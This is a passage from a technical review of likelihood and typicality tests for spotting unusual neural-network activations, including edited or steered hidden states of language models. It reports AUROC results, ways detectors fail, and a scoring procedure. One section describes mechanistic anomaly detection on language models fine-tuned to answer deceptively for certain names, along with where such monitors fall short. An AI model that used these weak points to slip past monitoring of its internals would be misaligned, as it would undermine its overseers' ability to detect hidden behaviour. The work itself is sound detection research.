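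Errors in the estimates can't explain a spread this large, because two networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 images gave almost the same log-likelihoods, typically differing by about 94 nats for an image of this size. The spread reflects real differences between photographs, with simple images again scoring highest and densely textured ones lowest. In the Gaussian example, by contrast, every state combines thousands of independent variations that average out.

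If the log-likelihoods of hidden states vary as much as those of photographs, with a standard deviation of 3,800 nats, a typicality test on a single state could miss a rise of 2,048 nats, the amount mean ablation causes in the Gaussian example. The test would easily catch that rise if the log-likelihoods varied as little as a Gaussian's. Computing their standard deviation over a few thousand held-out states will show which case is closer.

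Photographs' scores have a long tail on the high side. A symmetric rule has to be wide enough to cover that tail, which makes it far too lenient on the low side. Under the fitted Gumbel curve, a symmetric rule with 1% false alarms flags images more than about 12,000 nats from the average, but only 0.5% of real photographs lie more than 6,700 nats below the average. Using separate cut-offs at the 0.5th and 99.5th percentiles of held-out scores fixes this.

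Guth and colleagues also warn that their training method does not control the log-likelihood away from the data, so using it to detect foreign inputs may be unreliable. Diffusion models in general have this problem. Two networks may assign very similar log-likelihoods to real photographs but different ones to foreign images.

### Using more than one statistic

Distance from the average log-likelihood is a poor measure of typicality if real states fall into groups. Suppose half of them belong to a group whose spread is 10% smaller in every direction. In 4,096 dimensions, that group's log-likelihoods are about 4,096 × ln(1/0.9) ≈ 432 nats higher than the other half's. The overall average is midway between the two groups, where there are hardly any real states, so a foreign state with a log-likelihood near that average would look typical.

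The method in *Density of States Estimation* avoids this by estimating how common each log-likelihood is among real inputs. It does the same for other statistics, and for Glow the full set is the log-likelihood, the base log-density and the volume term. The method fits a smoothed histogram to each statistic on the training data, then adds the logarithms of the three histogram heights at a new input's values. A low total marks the input as unlike the training data. Adding the logarithms treats the statistics as independent, but the log-likelihood is the sum of the other two. A second version fits a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training inputs using all three statistics together.

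The paper compares both versions with plain likelihood and with the typicality test on single images. The numbers are AUROCs:

| Real and foreign data | Likelihood | Typicality | Histograms | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 0.064 | 0.870 | 0.973 | 0.955 |
| CIFAR-10, ImageNet | 0.794 | 0.754 | 0.914 | 0.930 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.520 | 0.548 | 0.569 | 0.571 |
| CIFAR-10, the same images upside down | 0.505 | 0.501 | 0.533 | 0.523 |
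| House numbers, CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.988 | 0.962 |
| Celebrity faces, CIFAR-10 | 0.404 | 0.634 | 0.861 | 0.949 |

Typicality works in the inverted case, where plain likelihood scores outliers above normal data, and does only slightly worse than plain likelihood where that already works. Adding statistics improves on typicality alone in most rows. But no method could tell upside-down photographs from upright ones, though people easily can. The flipped images have the same colours, textures and contrasts, which seem to determine the likelihood. A concept edit could be similarly hard to detect if it changes what a state represents but leaves most of its statistics unchanged.

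The choice of statistics for hidden states depends on the density model. If a flow has a fixed volume term, splitting its log-likelihood adds no information, because that term is the same for every hidden state. A diffusion model provides more statistics, since its denoising error at each noise level can serve as a separate one.

*Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-Preserving Maps* (Li, Basri and Kluger, 2025) applied the original single-image test to a newer kind of model, a cascaded diffusion model. The model splits an image into a coarse version and several layers of finer detail, then models each layer given the coarser ones. The split preserves volume, so the log-likelihoods of the layers add up to that of the image. The test used the variational bound in place of the exact likelihood.

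For CIFAR-10 against house numbers, their better version reached an AUROC of 0.74. It separated images of a single constant colour from real ones perfectly, whereas plain likelihood under Glow had an AUROC of 0. The 0.74 is modest for a model with one of the best likelihoods then published for CIFAR-10, and it is lower than the 0.870 that Glow achieved in the table above. Li, Basri and Kluger quote 0.46 from earlier work for the typicality test on the same pair. Results for single inputs evidently depend heavily on the model.

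Another variant tests a flow's base vector z, which should follow a standard Gaussian, by measuring how far its length is from √n, where n is the number of coordinates. Nalisnick and colleagues found this test erratic. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected only 35% of batches of 25 house-number images. When Glow was trained on clothing images, the test rejected 96% of pairs of letter images but no batches of digit images, whatever the batch size.

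*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty* (Osada et al., 2022) attributes such failures to reducing a whole vector to its length. In five dimensions, the vector (√5, 0, 0, 0, 0) has exactly the typical length, although its first coordinate is unusually large. In 4,096 dimensions, (64, 0, …, 0) also has the typical length, although its first coordinate is 64 standard deviations from zero.

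Their remedy combines the length with the flow's reconstruction error, which tends to be large where the flow stretches space strongly. They first move z along its own direction by a penalty

ξ = −sign(‖z‖ − √n) · ((‖z‖ − √n)/√n)²

multiplied by a chosen constant λ. They then run the flow backwards from the shifted vector and measure the distance between the result and the original input. A vector of typical length doesn't move, so its score is just the rounding error of the inverse. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector of length 72 moves 16 times as far as one of length 66.

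Osada and colleagues' methods averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on ImageNet photographs, but the approach may work less well on hidden states. Regularization should keep the flow's inverse accurate, in which case the rounding error is close to zero for both real and edited states. The score then depends on the length of z and on how strongly the inverse stretches space in that one direction, so (64, 0, …, 0) would again pass as normal.

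### Objections to typicality

Nalisnick and colleagues regarded the matching likelihoods of faces and CIFAR-10 photographs as a fundamental limitation of likelihood-based tests. *Density of States Estimation* argues that the likelihoods match only because their two terms, the base log-density and the volume term, happen to add up to similar totals. When the two terms are plotted against each other, the photographs separate clearly from the faces, which is why the AUROC rises from 0.634 to as much as 0.949. This answers the objection for that pair of datasets but not in general, because foreign inputs can match any fixed list of statistics, as the upside-down photographs nearly do.

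In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues object that the choice of statistic is arbitrary, since length is only one of many quantities that concentrate in high dimensions. For example, the average of 4,096 independent standard normal coordinates is close to zero, with a standard deviation of 1/64. By that measure, the mean vector is typical, while the vector (1, 1, …, 1), whose length is exactly 64, has an average 64 standard deviations from zero.

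The formal definition of typicality uses one specific statistic, the log-likelihood. Li and colleagues point out that typicality therefore depends on the choice of coordinates, as the log-likelihood does. If we describe the states in the Gaussian example by length and direction, the log-density peaks near length 64, where the samples are. Real states then differ in log-likelihood by only about 0.7 nats, and the mean vector has a log-likelihood of minus infinity. In these coordinates, the low-density rule detects mean ablation without a typicality test.

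The objection is sound, but it applies equally to plain likelihood, so it is no reason to prefer the one-sided rule. It does mean that researchers who call a state "atypical" have to say which statistic and coordinates they used. They should choose both before they look at the scores of edited states, because with enough statistics to choose from, they could make almost any edit look normal or abnormal.

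Zhang and colleagues attribute inversion to poor model fit and dispute that typical sets explain it at all. Two results from Nalisnick and colleagues lend them some support. First, the test's outcome depends as much on the model as on the data. The test rejected 99% of letter pairs using the variational autoencoder's likelihoods, but only 1% using the PixelCNN's. Second, following the definition strictly, by estimating the entropy from the model's own samples, made the test worse for Glow trained on clothing. It rejected no batches of 25 letters, whereas it had rejected all of them using the training average.

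The version that works checks whether a batch gets the same likelihoods as real data, not really whether it belongs to the model's typical set. That comparison is valid whatever causes the inversion, so a researcher can use the test without accepting the typical-set explanation. But if the cause is poor fit, a result from one density model may not hold for another, so it would be wise to run the test with at least two.

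All of these experiments used images, so they don't show how well typicality tests work on edited activations. The Gaussian example suggests that this will depend on the kind of edit. Moving a state 10% of the way towards the mean raises its log-likelihood by about 389 nats, or 8.6 standard deviations. A two-sided test would catch this edit, but the low-density rule would rate the edited state as more normal than the original. A steering vector usually lowers the likelihood, and a two-sided test is then slightly less sensitive than a one-sided test. If an edit lowers the log-likelihood by two standard deviations, a one-sided test with 1% false alarms catches 37% of edited states, and a two-sided test with the same false-alarm rate catches 28%.

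## How likelihood performs when the model is fitted to activations

Density models fitted to activations seldom show the well-known failure of pixel models. They still do badly on some tests, and how badly depends on the network that computes the activations, the density model and the foreign inputs. Most of the evidence comes from image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a vector. All of these studies scored activations that an unaltered network computed from real images or text, so Hinjos and Urcelay's steering experiment on a protein model is still the closest thing to a test on edited activations.

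### House numbers stop looking normal

When Glow was fitted to pixels, its likelihood separated CIFAR-10 photographs from SVHN house numbers with an AUROC of only 0.064. Kirichenko and colleagues reached 0.73 by fitting a flow to vectors from an ImageNet classifier. Two later studies did much better with 512-entry vectors from a ResNet-18, a small classifier trained to label CIFAR-10 images. Cook and colleagues reached 0.961 with a Glow flow, and Järve and colleagues reached 0.933 with the log-likelihood of a diffusion model.

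Ding and colleagues made the most direct comparison. Their diffusion model of CIFAR-10 images gave higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 itself, but the order reversed when they fitted a diffusion model to the ResNet-18 vectors of the CIFAR-10 images.

Using activations also helps with similar datasets. On pixels, likelihood barely separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 (AUROC 0.52). With activations, Järve and colleagues reached 0.869 on this pair. When they swapped the datasets and fitted a new model to CIFAR-100, they got 0.731. Held-out CIFAR-100 vectors scored lower than training vectors, so overfitting may explain part of the drop. Neither direction shows an inversion, whereas on pixels likelihood often worked almost perfectly in one direction and failed completely in the other.

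The encoder probably accounts for most of the improvement, because reducing the number of dimensions helps little by itself. Kim and colleagues compressed each CIFAR-10 image to 30 numbers with independent component analysis, a linear method that looks for statistically independent directions. A Real NVP flow fitted to those numbers had an AUROC of 0.31 against images of house numbers, compared with 0.23 when they kept 1,024 numbers per image. ResNet-18 keeps more than 30 numbers, but training on labels pushed it to keep information that distinguishes kinds of object.

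### The encoder matters more than the score

Ding and colleagues tested nine general-purpose encoders in the same way. They fitted a diffusion model to each encoder's vectors for ImageNet photographs and computed log-likelihoods from the probability flow. The foreign images came from four other collections, including close-up textures and the plants and animals of iNaturalist. A simple rival score was the distance from a vector to its 50th nearest neighbour in the training set. The table gives average AUROCs over the four collections for scores that use no ImageNet labels:

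| Encoder | Diffusion likelihood | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.952 | 0.925 |
| DINOv2 | 0.932 | 0.931 |
| Swin | 0.916 | 0.922 |
| DINO | 0.872 | 0.873 |
| ResNet-50d | 0.832 | 0.897 |
| DeiT | 0.829 | 0.855 |
| RepVGG | 0.820 | 0.878 |
| BiT | 0.817 | 0.852 |
| MAE | 0.638 | 0.666 |

Changing the encoder changes the likelihood's AUROC by up to 0.31, while the two scores differ by at most 0.065 on the same encoder. Likelihood is clearly better only on ViT. It does worst relative to the other score on the three convolutional networks, ResNet-50d, RepVGG and BiT. Ding and colleagues suggest that these need a larger diffusion model because their vectors have 2,048 or 2,560 entries, compared with 768 or 1,024 for the other encoders. If they are right, hidden states with 4,096 entries will need an even larger one.

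The results are worrying for MAE, an encoder that learns without labels by filling in hidden patches of an image. On iNaturalist, the likelihood of its vectors had an AUROC of 0.414, so the out-of-distribution images of plants and animals tended to get higher likelihoods than ImageNet photographs. Nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 0.480, and a third score, which measures how much of a vector lies outside the main directions of variation, had 0.425. Since three such different scores all fall below 0.5, the problem is probably in the vectors they share, and a better density model might not help.

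Perhaps MAE's vectors behave like pixels because filling in missing patches requires information about colours and textures, though Ding and colleagues didn't test this. Training without labels can't be the whole reason, since DINOv2 is also trained without them and reached 0.993 on iNaturalist.

The encoder also has to suit the images. In another experiment, Ding and colleagues fitted the diffusion model to encoder vectors from images of healthy tissue and used it to detect tumours. The AUROC was 0.613 with DINO, which was trained on everyday photographs, and 0.894 with Uni, which was trained on tissue images.

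Cook and colleagues looked for properties of an encoder that predict how well a flow fitted to its vectors detects textures. Across 80 ImageNet classifiers, detection was better when vectors of the same class lay close together (a correlation of 0.72) and worse when the vectors spread widely over the available space (−0.68). The tightness of the classes had almost no correlation with the classifier's accuracy, so a more accurate network isn't necessarily easier to monitor. The finding is hard to apply to language models, because their hidden states have no obvious classes. If it does apply, the mostly broad regions that Shafran and colleagues found in Llama's residual stream are a bad sign for detection.

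Li and colleagues object that activations can't reveal some foreign inputs, because training doesn't require a classifier to learn features that don't help with its own labels. They trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The network had not needed to learn to tell dogs from cats, and their activation vectors overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537. No other score could do much better on those vectors, however good the density model.

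To estimate how much information is missing in larger networks, they trained a linear classifier on both real and foreign vectors and treated its AUROC on held-out vectors as a ceiling. Even with the largest DINOv2 encoder, the ceiling was below 0.95 for ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from outside the usual thousand classes. The ceiling is approximate because a nonlinear detector might beat a linear one.

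Much of the remaining error came from directions that don't matter for the comparison. Li and colleagues recomputed the Mahalanobis distance using only the principal components that best distinguished each foreign dataset, which raised the AUROC by more than 0.10 on average. But the 32 components that worked best for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and iNaturalist, so picking the right components requires examples of what one wants to detect.

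### Whether a better fit helps

Järve and colleagues also compared several density models on the same ResNet-18 vectors. The simple ones were a single Gaussian and a mixture of 20 to 50 Gaussians, all with diagonal covariances. The "near" columns in the table refer to foreign images that resemble the real ones and the "far" columns to images that clearly differ:

| Score | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far |
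|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | 0.873 | 0.917 | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.522 | 0.638 |
| Single Gaussian | 0.692 | 0.754 | 0.705 | 0.672 | 0.709 | 0.772 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.629 | 0.648 | 0.636 | 0.751 | 0.649 | 0.658 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 | 0.816 | 0.932 |

The diffusion model beats both simple densities on the CIFAR datasets. On ImageNet-200, a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes, it is barely better than chance on near images and much worse than a Gaussian with no correlations. Nearest-neighbour distance does well on the same vectors, so the encoder can't be the cause. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small for 200 classes or needed more training. Comparing its held-out log-likelihood with the Gaussian's would help check this, but they report neither.

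The base log-density alone had AUROCs of 0.591 and 0.711 on ImageNet-200, somewhat better than the full log-likelihood, but it did slightly worse on CIFAR-100. The volume term therefore added more noise than information on ImageNet-200, the dataset the model had trouble with, which is another reason to record the two terms separately.

The studies have conflicting results on whether a better fit improves detection. Ding and colleagues trained diffusion models on DINOv2 vectors, varying the models' number of layers, learning rate and training time, and found that models with higher held-out likelihood were better detectors. Cook and colleagues found that detection got worse as longer training improved their flow's fit.

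Li and colleagues found the same with a much simpler model. They fitted a Gaussian mixture to ResNet-50 vectors of ImageNet photographs, with one component per class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes. They then blended this matrix step by step into the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. The held-out likelihood fell, as expected, but detection of ImageNet-OOD improved at every step. They take this as evidence that modelling the real data and detecting foreign data are different goals. They also give a one-dimensional example, in which moving a model away from the foreign points worsens its fit but improves detection.

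A small calculation shows how a wrong covariance can help. Suppose real states vary independently in 101 directions, with a standard deviation of 2 in one wide direction and 0.1 in each of 100 narrow ones. The two columns give the AUROC for foreign states that differ from real ones only by a fixed shift:

| Covariance used for the score | Shift of 4 in the wide direction | Shift of 0.5 in a narrow direction |
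|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Identity | 0.86 | 0.54 |

With the correct covariance, the score measures each of the 101 directions in units of its own spread and weights them equally, so ordinary variation in the narrow directions hides a shift of two standard deviations in the wide one. Replacing the covariance with the identity matrix turns the score into Euclidean distance, which depends mostly on the wide direction, so the score detects a shift there but misses one in a narrow direction.

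So the mixture result probably depends on where ImageNet-OOD differs from ImageNet, and blending in the identity matrix could just as well have made detection worse. Ding and colleagues instead varied how well their models had learned the same distribution, without systematically shifting weight from narrow directions to wide ones.

Steering vectors might resemble the wide case, because a difference of averages between two groups of real states tends to point along a direction in which real states already vary. If so, a well-fitted density could fail to detect a steering vector that ordinary distance would detect.

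### Easy and hard foreign inputs

The best single result on activations is also a good example of how much the choice of foreign data matters. Cook and colleagues fitted their flow to ResNet-50 vectors of ImageNet photographs and compared it with ReAct, a detector that caps the largest activations and then scores the classifier's outputs. The AUROCs were:

| Foreign images | Flow, vectors rescaled to length 1 | Flow, original lengths | ReAct |
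|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 0.982 | 0.870 | 0.904 |
| iNaturalist | 0.818 | 0.498 | 0.964 |
| SUN (scenes) | 0.786 | 0.602 | 0.944 |
| Places (scenes) | 0.725 | 0.589 | 0.919 |

The flow set a record on textures but trailed by at least 0.14 on every other dataset. Without rescaling, its scores didn't separate iNaturalist from ImageNet at all. Rescaling doesn't always help. On Swin-T, a transformer encoder, it raised the AUROC on textures from 0.879 to 0.929 but lowered it on Places from 0.796 to 0.770.

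The Diffusion Transformer that Li and colleagues tested, which works on compressed images, did reasonably well on iNaturalist and failed on textures, whereas this flow did better on textures than on iNaturalist. Which foreign inputs are easy to detect therefore depends on the detector.

Kim and colleagues tested a wider range of material. They fitted a NICE flow to ten sets of image and text embeddings (vectors from pretrained encoders) from ADBench, an anomaly-detection benchmark. Half of the normal examples in each set served as training data. The table compares the flow's likelihood with the best of six other deep detectors:

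| Dataset | Flow likelihood | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.953 | 0.941 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.946 | 0.938 |
| MVTec AD (industrial products) | 0.910 | 0.887 |
| MNIST-C (corrupted digits) | 0.895 | 0.884 |
| AG News | 0.759 | 0.725 |
| Yelp (reviews) | 0.697 | 0.675 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.655 | 0.609 |
| Amazon (reviews) | 0.619 | 0.605 |
| SVHN | 0.584 | 0.577 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.501 | 0.540 |

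Likelihood ranks first on nine of the ten tasks, but ranking first means little when the score is only 0.584. Normal and anomalous examples come from the same collection, so the SVHN task is to tell some house numbers from others, rather than from other photographs. For IMDB, ADBench treats negative reviews as anomalies. Sentiment is a common target for steering, and a flow fitted to the text embeddings could not detect a change in sentiment at all, although the reviews also differ in many other ways.

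Kim and colleagues don't count IMDB or the yeast data, where the flow's AUROC was 0.465, as failures of likelihood. Five of the six other methods scored higher than the flow on IMDB, but one did so by only 0.008, and the definition of failure requires even the smallest lead to exceed a set margin.

Kim and colleagues used margins between 0.3 and 0.6 for their main check, on 47 ordinary tabular datasets. With a margin of 0.3, likelihood could score 0.40 while every rival scored 0.69, and this would still not count as a failure under their definition. They also tried the average and the largest lead in place of the narrowest, but this could not have changed any verdict, because no rival led by more than 0.17 on any dataset.

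The definition helps in deciding whether a failure comes from the likelihood or the task. MAE's result on iNaturalist would also meet the definition, since the rival scores fell below 0.5 too. But knowing that other scores also fail doesn't help someone who needs a realism score.

Kim and colleagues attribute the smaller problems with embeddings than with pixels to weaker correlations between the entries. They estimate that CIFAR-10 embeddings vary locally in about 23 directions and SVHN embeddings in about 18, compared with 11 and 7 for the images. This may partly explain why inversion is rare. It doesn't explain the spread in the table, because the two datasets have similar intrinsic dimensions but AUROCs of 0.953 and 0.584.

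### Hidden states of language models

There is little direct evidence from language models. Most of it comes from work on mechanistic anomaly detection, which uses a model's internal states to flag answers produced in an unusual way. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on questions whose expected answer depends on a name in the prompt. The model should answer correctly when the name is "Alice" or similar, and follow a faulty rule of thumb when it is "Bob" or similar.

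The detectors were trained only on activations from easy questions with Alice-like names. They were then tested on picking out the Bob-like prompts among hard questions with new names. Johnston and colleagues used 16 names of each kind because an earlier version had used one of each, and the detectors had apparently been recognising those names. With more names, detection on Mistral got worse or stayed the same on every task but one.

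No detector worked across all models and tasks. On Llama, the average AUROCs for tasks other than arithmetic were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance. The detectors mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks.

Some methods did better when they could also use unlabelled states from the test set. On Mistral, one such method averaged 0.828 by fitting one Gaussian to the trusted states and another to the test states, then scoring each state by the ratio of the two densities. Another method, which searches for directions in which the test states vary more than the trusted ones, averaged 0.936. This fits the advice from the image literature to compare two densities instead of relying on one.

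EleutherAI also tested normalizing flows that it had already trained on layers 23 and 29 of the original Llama 3.1. The flows used a Laplace base distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal distribution. EleutherAI passed states from the fine-tuned Llama through these flows and scored the outputs in two ways. The density of the output under the base distribution gave generally poor results. The Mahalanobis distance of the output, with a mean and covariance estimated from the trusted prompts, did about as well as the Mahalanobis distance on the raw states, with very similar results on each dataset.

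The poor result for the base density is weaker evidence against likelihood than it seems. As EleutherAI describes it, the score leaves out the volume term, so it isn't the flow's log-likelihood. The flow was also trained on activations from the original model, while the scored states came from a fine-tuned model answering quiz questions. EleutherAI suggests that the fine-tuning or the prompts had shifted the states away from the base distribution. If so, Alice-like and Bob-like states would both be far from that distribution, and the score would mostly measure the shift they share. A researcher who steers a chat model and scores it with a density fitted to the original model could have the same problem.

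EleutherAI found the match between the two Mahalanobis distances somewhat surprising, but there is a simple possible reason. Suppose the flow acts almost linearly on the narrow range of states that quiz prompts produce, so that z = Ax + b for some invertible matrix A. The covariance of z is then AΣAᵀ, and the squared Mahalanobis distance of the output is

(x − μ)ᵀ Aᵀ (AΣAᵀ)⁻¹ A (x − μ) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

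The matrix A cancels, leaving exactly the distance on the raw states. A flow can improve on a single Gaussian only by transforming the space nonlinearly, and it may have done little of that over such a narrow range. A flow trained on the quiz states might do better, but the trusted sets were small compared with the dimension of the states.

EleutherAI found that the separation between the two kinds of state predicted detection quite well. It measured separation as the squared distance between the average Alice-like state and the average Bob-like state, divided by the total variance of the states. The Mahalanobis distance usually worked when this ratio was high and usually performed poorly when it was low. Llama had lower ratios than Mistral, even though it clearly behaved differently for the two kinds of name. Adding a fixed steering vector moves the average state by the vector's length,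 which again suggests that strong edits will be easier to detect than weak ones.

A more recent detector gets near-perfect results on three benchmarks, though this may be weaker evidence for density than it seems. *Hallucination as an Anomaly* (Nielsen, Cunegatti and colleagues, 2026) scores the final hidden state of an answer to judge whether the model has made something up. A small network f compresses the state h to a vector z of 128 entries. A probabilistic circuit C, which builds a density out of sums and products of simple one-dimensional densities, then scores z. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.98 on the question-answering benchmarks CoQA and SQuAD, 0.97 on TriviaQA, another question-answering benchmark, and 0.75 on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions.

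This detector learns from labels. Nielsen and colleagues train f and C together on states from factual answers, h⁺, and hallucinated ones, h⁻, by minimizing

α · E[−ln C(f(h⁺))] + (1 − α) · E[max(0, γ + ln C(f(h⁻)) − ln C(f(h⁺)))]

The first term raises the score of factual states. The second adds a penalty whenever a factual state does not score at least γ higher than a hallucinated one. The result is closer to a classifier whose output is a density than to a density fitted to factual states alone. Nielsen and colleagues use about 500 labelled examples by default and list the need for labels as a limitation.

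The score is also a poor measure of how densely real hidden states lie around h. The training objective doesn't correct for volume, so f can raise the density of factual states just by squeezing them together. In a flow, the log-determinant prevents this. The circuit's output isn't normalized either, although the paper calls it an exact likelihood. And because the language model reaches hallucinated states on its own, a sound realism score should accept them as normal. An AUROC near 1 on this task would suggest that such a score is flawed.

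### Edits bypass the encoder

A foreign image or text can affect an activation only through the network that processes it. If the network hasn't learned to tell dogs from cats, the difference is lost before it reaches the density model. An edit changes the activation directly, so its effect can't be lost in this way. In this respect, edited activations should be easier to detect than foreign inputs. The researcher also knows the edit's exact size and direction.

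Edited states could be harder to detect in other respects. Photographs differ from house numbers in almost everything, while a concept edit may leave most of a state unchanged. Each edited state also keeps the quirks of the real state it came from, so a detector has to pick out a small change from all the variation between real states.

These tests also leave out edits that move states towards the centre of the distribution, such as mean ablation. A density model that flags nearly all natural foreign text could still score those edits as highly realistic.

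## Scoring an edited hidden state and checking the score

Results on foreign text and images don't show how well a score works on a particular edit. Anyone who scores edited states has to check this on their own network, layer and edit, by comparing edited states with unedited ones and testing a few control edits whose effect on the score they can predict.

### The procedure

1. Hold out clean states, meaning states from unedited runs that played no part in fitting the density model. They should come from the edited layer and the same kind of token position as the edit, with one state per document.
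2. Compute the log-likelihood of every clean state.
3. Compute the log-likelihood of each state of interest before and after the edit.
4. Report the edited state's percentile among the clean scores, treating very low and very high percentiles as equally suspicious. Also report how much the edit changed the log-likelihood.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with a second density model of a different kind.

A hidden state's position can affect its likelihood because some tokens are the same in every prompt. Chat models, for example, put fixed marker tokens before each answer, and hidden states at these tokens probably vary much less than states at ordinary words. Their likelihoods may then all be high, so even an unedited state at a marker token would look suspicious compared with clean states from other positions.

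The number of clean states limits how precisely we can locate the tails. With 1,000 clean states and cut-offs at the 0.5th and 99.5th percentiles, only about five states lie beyond each cut-off, so the true false-alarm rate in each tail could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1%. With 10,000 clean states, the range narrows to about 0.4% to 0.6%.

Both scores in step 3 must come from the same text. Steering changes what a model writes, so edited and unedited runs soon contain different tokens, and comparing them would mix the effect of the edit with the effect of the new text. Mishra and colleagues avoided this in one comparison by feeding the steered answer back through the unsteered model. If the edit applies at only one layer, this recovers the exact state before the edit, because that state depends only on earlier layers. At later layers, the difference also includes effects that reach a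 token through attention to earlier edited tokens.

If the score before the edit shows that the state is already rare, the density model has seen few states like it, and its estimate of the change is less reliable. *Metacognitive Steering* (2026) uses a similar check at run time. Its controller reads the unsteered state and weakens the steering when that reading lies outside the training distribution.

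For step 5, a mixture of factor analyzers and a flow work well together because they tend to fail in different ways. If the mixture puts an edited state at the 2nd percentile and the flow puts it at the 60th, the result depends on the model and doesn't support any conclusion about the edit. Agreement is more reassuring, but different kinds of density model can share a bias. For example, several kinds assigned higher likelihoods to simple photographs.

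### A worked example

Suppose again that real states follow a standard Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions, where log-likelihoods average −5,812 nats with a standard deviation of about 45. The edit adds a vector of length 5 in a fixed direction. Let a be the state's coordinate along that direction before the edit. The edit changes a to a + 5 and leaves everything at right angles to it alone, so the log-likelihood changes by

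−½((a + 5)² − a²) = −12.5 − 5a

Across real states, a follows a standard normal distribution. The change in score therefore averages −12.5 nats, with a standard deviation of 5. The score falls unless a is below −2.5, which means it falls in about 99% of pairs.

Without pairing, the edit is hard to detect. The scores of an edited state and an unrelated clean state differ by 12.5 nats on average, but the difference has a standard deviation of 64 nats, so the AUROC is only about 0.58. Pairing helps because it compares each edited state with its own unedited version, which removes the variation in the other 4,095 directions.

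One state with a = 0.8 has a log-likelihood of −5,790 nats before the edit, which puts it at the 69th percentile of clean states. The edit lowers its score by 16.5 nats to −5,806.5, at the 55th percentile. The paired change clearly shows the edit, but the edited state's score is still slightly above the median for clean states.

The same calculation works for a Gaussian with any covariance if we replace the length of the added vector with its Mahalanobis length m. The average fall is m²/2 nats. If Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve below t, the score falls in a share Φ(m/2) of pairs, and the unpaired AUROC is approximately Φ(m² / (2√(n + m²))). For n = 4,096:

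| Mahalanobis length | Average fall in nats | Pairs in which the score falls | Unpaired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 69% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 93% | 0.53 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 99% | 0.58 |
| 10 | 50 | over 99.9% | 0.78 |
| 20 | 200 | over 99.9% | 0.999 |

If a state scores lower after an edit, the edit has moved it to lower density, but the new state may still be realistic. In this example, adding any fixed vector, even a very short one, lowers the average score. The scores of real states also differ by much more than 12.5 nats, the average drop caused by the edit. For example, a real state at the 60th percentile scores about 23 nats higher than one at the 40th. The paired change is therefore best for comparing edits, such as two steering vectors or two strengths, and the percentile is best for judging whether an edited state is unusual.

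### Control edits

Each of the following controls has a predictable effect when real states follow the standard Gaussian:

| Control | Average change in nats | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Add a random vector of length 5 | −12.5 | Whether the concept's direction matters, or only the size of the edit |
| Move the state 5 units towards the mean | +307 | Whether the score rewards shrinking |
| Replace the state with the mean | +2,048 | Whether the score prefers an average to real states |
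| Swap in a real state from another prompt | 0 | Whether the percentiles are calibrated |

In a standard Gaussian, a random vector lowers the score as much as a concept vector of the same length, so the drop isn't evidence of anything specific to the concept. But if half of the directions have a standard deviation of 2 and the other half 0.5, a random vector of length 5 lowers the score by about 27 nats on average, while a vector of that length along one of the wide directions lowers it by about 3. A concept vector computed as a difference of averages probably lies mostly along wide directions, so it should lower the score less than a random vector does. If it lowers the score at least as much, the edit probably moves hidden states in a direction along which real ones vary little.

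Moving a state 5 units towards the mean changes its log-likelihood about 25 times as much as a concept edit of the same length, and with the opposite sign. The edit's effect on the state's distance from the mean is therefore worth reporting alongside the likelihood.

If the mean scores better than real states, the score is not a valid measure of realism. Plain log-likelihood fails this test in the Gaussian example, and even the two-sided percentile may fail it if the likelihoods of clean states vary as widely as those of photographs. A score that fails can't be used to show that an edit is realistic, although a very low percentile may still be a useful warning.

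Swapping in real states should give percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the score should rise about as often as it falls. If the percentiles bunch together, the clean states don't match the ones in use, perhaps because they come from a different kind of text.

### Ordinary for the layer, impossible for the prompt

Most density models of activations, including the one from Luo and colleagues, score each token's state without its context, so they can't detect a state that is common at its layer but wrong for its prompt. Better calibration can't fix this. For example, if the swap puts a state from a cooking recipe into the middle of a question about tax law, the state can score as ordinary even though the network would not produce it there. A concept edit can create the same sort of mismatch.

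One remedy is to predict each state from its context and fit the density to the prediction errors. Suppose a linear prediction from the previous token's state explains 75% of the variance in every direction of the Gaussian example. The errors then have a standard deviation of 0.5, so an edit of length 5 has a Mahalanobis length of 10, and the unpaired AUROC rises from 0.58 to 0.78. Swapping in an unrelated real state now lowers the average score by about 12,300 nats, whereas before it left the average unchanged.

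The full prompt completely determines the network's state, so a perfect predictor given the full prompt would have no error on clean states, and every edit would look impossible. The score would then only test whether this prompt produces exactly this state. The predictor should therefore use only the part of the context that the edited state is supposed to fit, such as the topic or the format.

The proof by Mishra and colleagues goes further by covering every possible prompt. They treat the distance between a steered state and a natural one as a function of the network's weights. If the network is built from real-analytic functions, which equal their own power series near every point, the distance is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. So if the two states differ for even one choice of weights, randomly drawn weights make them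 match exactly with probability zero.

The result needs several assumptions:

- The network must use real-analytic activation functions such as GELU or tanh. ReLU, which has a kink at zero, doesn't qualify.
- Training must start from random weights and take a finite number of gradient steps.
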